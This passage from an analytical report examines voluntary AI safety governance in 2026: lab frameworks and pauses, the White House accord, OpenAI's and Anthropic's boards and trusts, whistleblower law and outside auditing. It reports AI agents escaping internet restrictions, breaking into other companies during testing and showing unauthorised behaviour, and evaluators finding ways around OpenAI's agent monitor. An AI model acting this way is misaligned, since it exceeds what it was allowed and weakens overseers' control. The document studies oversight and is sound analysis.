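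These clauses are reasonable for each company but risky for the industry, because if every developer may relax its rules when a competitor does, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all. OpenAI's conditions slow this down, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

OpenAI's later changes mostly added rules. In May 2026 it published a second policy to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the second policy covers models the company has released and only some risks from models it uses internally. In November, the company announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it would require a safety case (an argument backed by evidence) and a review before a model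 moves from research to staff use and then to release.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to revise a safety policy. They learn which tests are useless, and a policy frozen in 2023 would not cover dangers that nobody had foreseen. Stelling and colleagues ask for a log of every change and the reason for it, since outsiders otherwise struggle to tell whether a change corrects a policy or weakens it. Anthropic was at least candid about why it dropped its pause, and Musk gave the governors the same reason in 2017. That reason does not explain the change on insiders, because guarding weights against a company's own staff costs money but doesn't require anyone to stop training.

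### The pauses of autumn 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their most valuable work within the year. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. An agent in a training run had bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

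During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. After the pause, OpenAI ran its frontier training without live internet access and built a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

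The pause was expensive and led to real repairs, but it came after a failure. It was OpenAI's second pause in two months, and the company chose when to start it, when to end it and what counted as fixed. Adler had criticized the labs' temporary slowdowns on these grounds in early September, calling them a good first step but telling Fortune (2026) that the public needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

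Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because no incident forced it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

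*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

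Both can be right, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic might lose to its competitors, while the forecasters were estimating what the world gains. They estimated that the world gains about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic gives up. That estimate comes from a model and could be far off, but a low figure is plausible when Anthropic continues smaller-scale research and other laboratories keep training. Gan's result for restraint by a single laboratory also suggests a low figure.

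Some critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The delay counts against that view, since Anthropic gave up time that a purely commercial company would have used. Amodei does not present the delay as a substitute for law, and he proposes legislation in the same essay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sorts the proposed legislation into five principles, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

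Nine months before the delay, Anthropic had removed the promise that might have required it. In November, the company applied a standard it had only "recently decided" to adopt. That was stricter than its written policy, which would also have allowed it to proceed without a delay.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's training was still on hold, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connected its language on hacking with a run of incidents at three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Each company promised four layers of control:

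1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and stop it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

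This is more than most of the frameworks offered in 2025, when seven of the twelve companies scored nothing on internal audit. But the accord names no capability at which a company must stop. The standard for the auditor is also weak. According to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed. Avani Desai, who runs a company that sells AI assessments, wrote of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

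The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The scaled-back executive order that Trump signed in June is also voluntary. It lets developers submit their most advanced models for up to a month of national-security vetting before release (Newsday, 2026).

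Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).

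The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents or a failure to take responsibility. One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system through which laboratories report breaches and other problems. However, Stan (2026) noted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. It is therefore unclear what would happen to a company that did not report a problem.

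Deadlines followed on 3 December. By the end of the month, each of the six companies is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

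The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. They have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Even so, an outsider can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, while most of the promises made in 2023 could not be checked this way.

### What makes a company keep a voluntary promise

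The earlier release example helps to show which promises are likely to last. A company that skips the extra testing gains *b*, $200 million, and bears *λpH*, $50 million of the expected harm. Suppose it has also published a promise to test, and let *k* be what it expects to lose by breaking the promise, through departing staff, wary customers or bad press. It now tests if

*λpH* + *k* > *b*

which means that *k* has to exceed $150 million.

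Promises that cost little to keep easily pass this test. Most of the leading companies publish a framework and run a standard set of tests, both of which are inexpensive for a large developer. Lawmakers have also built on these policies. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though that adds almost nothing to *k* in this example.

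Companies are most likely to break the promises that are expensive to keep, and they control much of what determines *k*. A company can word a promise so vaguely that nobody can prove a breach, or keep its test results private so that nobody learns of one. It can also amend an expensive promise before it comes due and face a few days of criticism. The value of *b* grows with the stakes. Basu reported that in the week of the accord, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

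OpenAI's September pause fits this account fairly well, because another escape during training could have hurt the company itself, which raised *λ*. Altman said that OpenAI would also put off selling shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety. Anthropic's delay fits less well. The most likely explanation is that its leaders care about harm to strangers, as the worried chief executive in the example did.

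Public opinion could raise *k*. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken two weeks before the accord, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But people can punish a company only for failures they hear about, and only if it promised something. Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 pledges but did not sign the accord, and no Chinese developer signed it.

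## Boards, trusts and employees as checks inside a company

In the White House accord, each company promised an internal safety team and a board committee to oversee it. Such bodies matter most when the chief executive wants to release a model and someone else in the company wants to stop it. The closest thing to a test of such a check came at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back five days later. The pauses of autumn 2026 did not test these checks, because the companies' own leaders appear to have wanted to pause.

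### How OpenAI's board lost

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission, and investors could not vote for them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive or halt any release they knew about. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

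On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave the staff no examples. Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to quit, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

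Money was one reason the staff rebelled. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without Altman. Many employees also admired him, or resented a decision that nobody would explain.

The directors still had all their legal powers, but using them would have defeated the board's purpose. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. If the staff had moved there, they would have continued the same work at a company the nonprofit did not control. A law that also covered Microsoft would have prevented them from avoiding oversight by moving, but a company's board cannot impose rules on another company.

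The crisis provides only limited evidence of whether a safety veto can work. Some reports traced the dismissal partly to safety concerns, but the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. The directors might also have kept more staff support if they had published their evidence.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School see a pattern in such cases, Gioino reports. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Unilever lost billions in market value, then overrode the directors and gave the distributor permanent rights. Fried argues that OpenAI's board likewise achieved the opposite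 of what it wanted, since Altman stayed and the directors and researchers most worried about safety left. Three companies, including Anthropic, are a small sample, but it is plausible that a board or trust that causes large losses gives everyone who bears them a reason to get rid of it.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

When OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025, its business became a *public benefit corporation*, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the corporation and appoints all its directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards.

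On paper, the committee's veto is stronger than any power Anthropic's trustees have. But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so largely the same people decide how to grow the business and whether to restrain it. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board. The veto also applies to release, but the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in 2026 did so during testing.

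The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated safety conditions before letting the restructuring go ahead, so OpenAI can't simply drop the committee. Fried expects that OpenAI might ask them to relax the agreement if its terms made it harder to sell shares to the public.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gives some control to outsiders with no financial stake in it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees at that time as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; the security expert Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

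Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes how its directors are elected. The Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three.

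Suppose that Amodei wanted to release a model and the trustees thought it was too dangerous:

1. The trustees could advise him against it. They could not order him to stop, because the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, explains.
2. They could urge the four directors they elect to block the release.
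3. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with people who would.
4. The new majority could overrule Amodei or dismiss him.
5. The founders could then respond. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

Replacing directors is slow and a developer can release a finished model in a day, so the Trust is better suited to changing a company's direction over months than to stopping a particular launch. Mowshowitz also thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and none of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. They could hire advisers, but Anthropic would have to supply much of the information those advisers needed.

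The power to change the Trust's terms has moved. Before the share sale, a supermajority of investors could abolish the Trust and remove its directors. Fried liked this "kill switch" because it would make the trustees back off before they did serious damage to the business. That reassures investors, but trustees who back off whenever investors object can't do much to restrain them. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the same worry and warned that real power in an AI company may not match its formal rules.

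Outside investors now have much less say. According to the filing, holders of the publicly offered shares generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote, and Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster releases, but it gives more power to the founders, whom the Trust may one day need to restrain. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The special share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

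The founders also have a lot of money at stake. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports a November offering price of $83. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at that price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

Public benefit status adds limited protection. It lets directors put safety ahead of profit without breaching their duty to shareholders, but does not require them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike the balance, so an outsider harmed by a model cannot sue on those grounds. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

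### xAI inside SpaceX

Musk's AI company, xAI, has no comparable oversight body. It began as a Nevada public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and raised $75 billion in its June initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

SpaceX's board could in principle stop a Grok release, but Musk has long controlled most of the company's votes, so its directors need his support to keep their seats. The accord he signed calls for an independent board committee, whose members would also need his support to keep their seats. In 2015 Musk was considering bylaws that would have required a board's consent before OpenAI released anything dangerous, but he has not announced a similar rule for xAI.

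| Developer | Who could formally stop a release against the chief executive's wishes | What could defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's safety committee | The Foundation's directors, most of whom also run the company's board |
| Anthropic | A board majority, which the Trust elects | The founders and employees voting together |
| xAI | SpaceX's board | Musk's votes |

### Employees who object

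Employees usually see a problem before any director does. They can raise it with a manager, take it to the board or an outsider, or resign. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". A resignation draws attention, but it also leaves one fewer worried person inside the company when it makes its next decision.

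On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not describe the breach.

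The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

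Both accounts may be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a laboratory has good reason to guard details that would help a thief or a hacker. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the rule was reasonable or whether OpenAI enforced it evenly. OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the breach and chose the penalty, so it had a conflict of interest even if its decision was correct. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly, which could happen whichever side is right.

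An employee can also speak out without leaving the company. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Such a warning informs outsiders but does not give the employee the power to stop a training run.

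### The price of an employee's shares

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so an employee who argues for a delay could lose money by it. A hypothetical researcher with $5 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a delay cut the share price by 4%, while nearly all the benefit of preventing an accident would go to strangers.

Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Selling weakens the conflict of interest, but anyone who sold the full 10% still had 90% of their holding tied to the share price. Employees also receive a separate class of share that pays nothing and carries votes on a few matters. If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, employees could help to overrule the trustees, even though employees have a great deal to lose from a delay and the trustees have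 nothing to lose. They would do so by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board.

A company can also use shares to keep employees silent. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit papers, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the clause after Vox exposed it, and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The threat may still have pressured employees to sign, because they had to decide before knowing that.

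### What whistleblower law covers

California has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. Its law covers employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of this law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report.

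The law covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not list journalists or private evaluators such as METR, so it probably would not protect a researcher punished for talking to them. An engineer who discovers a danger outside their own work may not qualify either, and most contractors would not. California's general whistleblower law does, however, protect employees who report illegal conduct.

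Federal law protects employees who report fraud against shareholders at listed companies, which now include Anthropic and SpaceX. A researcher at either company would have a claim if they believed it had misled investors about its safeguards, but not if they believed a model was dangerous and the company had disclosed the danger. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed wider national protection for AI workers in May 2025. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. All these laws help mainly after the employer retaliates, and a court may take years to award compensation, by which time the warning may no longer be useful.

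### The proposals in "Who Can Say No?"

A more direct remedy is to give particular people the authority to stop a decision. In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give away control to AI "one delegation at a time", in organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse. They ask every developer to say who inside can stop a system, who answers for approving it, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. A proper answer must contain a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop the system that somebody has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has.

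The paper's first measure is a record of every consequential decision, written before anyone acts on it. The record names the person who decided and includes any challenge. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead, and their name stays out of the public summary. The paper models this on the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory without being punished.

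The next check is a supervisor inside each laboratory, who would have an employee's access but be paid from a pooled fund, so that no laboratory pays its own supervisor. The supervisor could stop the laboratory from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. A concern would go first to a named executive, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

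The third measure is to publish both how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A widening gap would be a sign that the developer was starting new models before it had dealt with the problems in the last one. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not treat any ratio as safe, and they expect companies to try to game both figures.

A laboratory could publish its decision records, its figures and a map of who holds which power next week, without anyone's permission. Giving an outsider the power to stop the laboratory would require a contract, and arguably only a law would make that power last. Companies might well agree to publish because it takes little effort, but for the same reason publication may change little. Its main benefit is that a company where nobody can overrule the chief executive would have to admit it.

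Personal accountability can also backfire. The paper cites surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients, and an AI manager whose name is on the record might similarly choose whatever is easiest to defend. The paper's fifty historical examples, from football referees to bank supervisors, illustrate personal accountability but do not prove that it would work for AI. Three of its authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, which companies might need if they adopted the proposals.

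### Whether insiders know best

Defenders of internal checks reply that insiders have knowledge no outsider can match. Insiders watch a model throughout its training and know which tests it nearly failed, while outsiders see what the company thinks to show them. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede much of this. The supervisor they propose would depend on the laboratory for access and for help interpreting its findings, and many qualified candidates would have worked for a laboratory or hope to.

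Yet insiders can miss things too. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. They had full access for those two months, but apparently nobody had both the job of connecting the signals and the time to do it.

The reply is a much stronger argument for letting employees speak than for leaving the decision to their employer, because insiders' knowledge does little good if management can ignore or dismiss them. OpenAI fired three people who had worked on the kinds of problem that outsiders find hardest to see. In other dangerous industries, the law protects employees who act on what they know. US federal rules let any worker on an offshore oil installation stop work that looks unsafe, and forbid nuclear operators from punishing employees who raise safety concerns.

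## Outside evaluators and auditors, and who pays them

OpenAI could dismiss three safety researchers because it employed them, but it cannot dismiss an outside evaluator's staff. That is the main attraction of outside evaluation. But outside evaluators see only what the developer agrees to show them. The White House accord also leaves each company to hire its own auditor, so each company will pay the auditor that judges it.

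### Tests, reviews and audits

People use the word "audit" loosely for three kinds of work. In a test, the evaluator gives a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and scores the results. In a review, the evaluator reads the developer's own safety evidence and judges whether it supports the company's conclusions. In an audit proper, the auditor checks the company itself against a stated standard, for example by asking whether staff ran every test the safety policy requires, or who can copy the model's weights.

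A model can pass every test even if the company guards its weights badly, so testing can't replace an audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, and to cover models that a company uses only internally. They sort audits into four levels, according to how much the auditor must rely on the company's word. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. At the highest level, which they say is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

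In practice, an outside evaluation can be part test and part review. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. An outsider working this way can spot faulty reasoning but would struggle to tell whether a reported score was wrong.

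### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In a later, much deeper assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Their work was equivalent to that of two and a half full-time people over that period, or roughly half a year of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic also gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace.

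METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It rests mostly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

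METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was accurate, but it gave readers little indication of how close to two the company thought the figure was.

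METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer without access to confidential data would have had little basis for that disagreement.

The public still has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, especially from a company that wants the industry to slow down, but outsiders cannot check it. METR was allowed to disclose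 that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

That right was an improvement on METR's earlier terms. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, though it did not.

| METR's work, by month of publication in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic did with them |
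|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic's scores and answers, plus a few tests | Review and edit | METR signed off the final text |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| Research speed, November | Interviews and internal data | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |

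Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could only report this. In October, the legal scholar Aswad doubted in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* that such arrangements would create meaningful oversight.

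Even so, evaluators with inside access do find faults. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for ways around the system that monitors its internal agents, and they found several, as Bot Mutiny reported. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected working systems, but METR had not verified the fixes.

### When the company chooses its own auditor

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan suspected that the auditors were pleasing their clients. They worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

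Their trial covered 473 plants over two years. They left 240 of them under the old system, in which each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. For the other 233, they made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, whatever the report said.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
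- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the technicians' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the technicians found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors first decided that a plant would pass and then chose a reading to fit.

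Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the improvement did not come from selecting more honest firms. Plants with reformed audits also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which risked the heaviest penalties once the regulator had accurate readings.

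A short calculation helps to explain why. Let *g* be what an auditor loses by delivering an unwelcome report, *d* the chance that somebody exposes a false one, and *L* what the auditor loses if that happens. An auditor who cared only about money would falsify the report if

*g* > *dL*

As an invented example, suppose an unwelcome report costs an auditor $2 million in future fees, and a false one carries a 10% chance of a $5 million loss. The auditor then loses $2 million by being honest but only $500,000 on average by lying. Random assignment and a pooled fee bring *g* close to zero. Rechecking half of all reports would also make honesty the less costly choice, by raising the expected cost of lying to $2.5 million. The researchers changed both sides of the inequality at once, so their trial cannot show which change mattered most.

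Credit ratings provide a second test, in a market more like AI because three agencies dominate it. Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated among bonds whose issuers were likely to pay more in fees or had more to gain from a higher rating.

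Lenient ratings proved costly in the financial crisis. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 later lost it. Payment by issuers was only part of the reason, since the agencies also used poor models of house prices. The comparison from the 1970s is better evidence about the effect of payment, because both agencies rated the same bonds.

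One reason credit rating agencies stopped charging investors was that photocopiers let a subscriber share ratings with people who hadn't paid. AI evaluators face a harder version of this problem because their work protects the general public, whom they can't bill. Their funding therefore has to come from developers, donors or taxpayers.

### How much of this applies to AI

In Gujarat, a pollution auditor who depended on one company's goodwill reported what that company wanted. An AI auditor in the same position would be under the same pressure, because the incentive doesn't depend on what is being audited. Like the old Gujarat system, the accord leaves auditors dependent on the goodwill of the company they audit.

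The remedy is harder to apply to AI audits. The law sets a numerical limit on a factory's emissions, and a technician with the right instrument can repeat the measurement. There is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to escape its developer's control, so two honest evaluators may disagree, and their disagreement would not prove that either had cheated. Random rechecks would work best for the parts of an AI audit that are as easy to verify as emissions, such as whether a required test took place or whether an employee could copy the weights.

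Evaluators also depend more on each client when there are few developers. An evaluator that offends one of 473 plants has 472 other possible clients, but one that offends OpenAI may lose a large part of the market. If only three evaluators are qualified, each will probably be assigned to the same developer again soon, even if assignment is random. The developer could then reward a friendly evaluator with better access or a job, even though it no longer pays the fee.

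*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier laboratories. That removes fees from *g* but leaves access and job prospects in it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that financial independence has shifted the problem rather than solved it, because no law requires developers to give METR access. METR admits that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

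### What AEF-1 requires, and what it misses

Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, to deal with these pressures. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, published it in December 2025. The nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist on which evaluators record whether they met its conditions.

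Joe Bak-Coleman, a social scientist, has become the standard's most detailed critic. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he went through the standard's clauses on 3 December and described what each would allow.

| Subject | What AEF-1 asks | What Bak-Coleman says it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Control (clause 2.2) | The developer under evaluation must not control the evaluator, financially or as an organisation | Control by a competitor of that developer |
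| Shares (clause 2.4) | The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts, including a competitor's stake in it | Shares held by a brother or sister, and donors' own stakes in AI companies |
| Employment (clause 2.4, item 5) | Whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Jobs they have just left, past consulting and pending job offers |

His example on employment comes from METR's work at Anthropic. One member of the team had been discussing a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR still answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, which was correct as the question was worded. It disclosed the talks separately and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The checklist's failure to catch this conflict supports Bak-Coleman's criticism of the standard, but METR was more careful than the standard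 requires.

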